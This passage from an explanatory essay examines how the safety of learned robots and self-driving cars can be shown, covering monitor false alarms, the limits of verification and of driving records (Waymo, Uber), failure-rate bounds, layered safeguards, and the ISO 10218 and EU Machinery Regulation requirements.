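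Sensitive monitors produce false alarms. If a monitor makes ten checks per second and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the robot stops unnecessarily about once every 2.8 hours. Developers may then make the monitor less sensitive or delay its response, as Uber did with its one-second pause.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a system will stay within given limits. The National Academies report that such methods for neural networks work on small image collections but are orders of magnitude behind current vision systems. Existing methods cannot give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, the large pretrained networks that include the backbones of VLAs. A simple monitor that compares a distance with a threshold is much easier to analyse, which is a strong reason to keep some safeguards separate from the learned policy.

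### What an operating record can show

A company could point to how the robot has performed in use instead of studying the rule it learned. That record includes combinations of conditions that no tester thought to list. If blue sleeves are common where the robot works, the record will reflect how the robot behaves around them, even if nobody has noticed the connection. People also judge human drivers mostly by their driving records.

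Waymo has relied on this argument. According to Government Technology, its cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. In Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, points out that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision and says he is confident that Waymo's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Human drivers make this mistake too, as the five other vehicles in Austin show. To compare the error rates, researchers would have to know how often each group encounters a stopped bus.

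Waymo also discovered the school-bus fault through its driving record, but that record applies only to the software that produced it. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles before the release that introduced the fault, so those miles could not show how the new prediction method would behave. Developers can replay recorded encounters with each new version in simulation, but this works only if the simulated bus reacts as a real one would and the recordings include the encounters that matter.

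Estimating the rate of a rare harm also takes a very long record. By the zero-failure bound, even 100 million miles without a death would be consistent with a rate of up to three deaths per 100 million miles, while the average on American roads is a little over one. The short stretch of road in Tempe where the woman died had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in the previous ten years, but the car's software was still unsafe there.

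Human supervision can also hide a system's faults. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes in autonomous mode before the fatal one, as Transport Topics reports, and most were not the fault of Uber's technology. But the operator in Tempe told investigators that the car would sometimes swerve towards a bicycle. If an operator corrects such a swerve in time, there is no crash to record, so the crash record reflects the operator's corrections as well as the car's driving. Developers also need to record interventions and near misses.

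Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault that gets through can affect thousands of machines at once. All 3,067 Waymo vehicles in the recall had the affected software. A software update can also correct thousands of vehicles within days, if the company has found the right cause.

### From 97% to one error in a billion

In Frueh's article, George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, says people in machine learning may be satisfied with a performance of 95% or 97%, while in safety-critical systems "we'd like errors of 10⁻⁹", or one in a billion. An error rate of 3% is 30 million times as high. The comparison is loose, because a wrong label does not always cause an accident, and safety engineers often count failures per hour rather than per decision. But the remaining gap is far too large for a few points of extra accuracy to close.

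Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate directly. The zero-failure bound requires about three billion independent attempts without a failure, which would take a single robot about 5,700 years at one attempt per minute.

Engineers therefore combine safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 1,000, and their failures are independent, all three miss the same action one time in a billion. But if darkness makes all three fail at once in one of every 100,000 dangerous actions, the combined failure rate is at least 10,000 times as high. A force limit, a laser scanner and a camera-based monitor are more likely to fail independently than three neural networks trained on the same recordings.

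### Standards and law

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has one part for the robots and another for the installations that use them. The 2025 edition, the first since 2011, incorporated much of the guidance on contact forces and separation from ISO/TS 15066. The standard relies mainly on safety functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and protective fields, which engineers must show to be reliable. A common requirement, performance level d, corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per ten million hours. This rate covers cases where a stop or limit fails to operate when needed, but not cases where a policy chooses the wrong object.

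ISO 10218 was written for industrial settings and assumes that stopping a robot generally makes it safer, an assumption that doesn't suit robots that have to balance. In 2025, a committee was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, but it would not settle what is safe in a home. Aaron Prather of ASTM International, a standards organisation, told Deccan Herald that humanoids are not inherently unsafe but need clear guidelines, and that homes are "new territory", especially for humanoids that people control remotely.

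The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A camera system that learns to recognise people and stops the robot could fall under this rule, although it is debatable whether a network counts as self-evolving if its parameters stay fixed after training. A VLA that only chooses and performs tasks, with a conventional force limiter as its safeguard, would not need the outside assessment on this ground.

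The regulation also requires that the control systems of self-evolving machines not cause actions beyond the machines' defined tasks and movement space. A manufacturer can enforce the movement space with fixed limits on the arm. Enforcing the task is much harder, because a robot may stay within its permitted space and make the same movements whether it hands over the right medicine or the wrong one.
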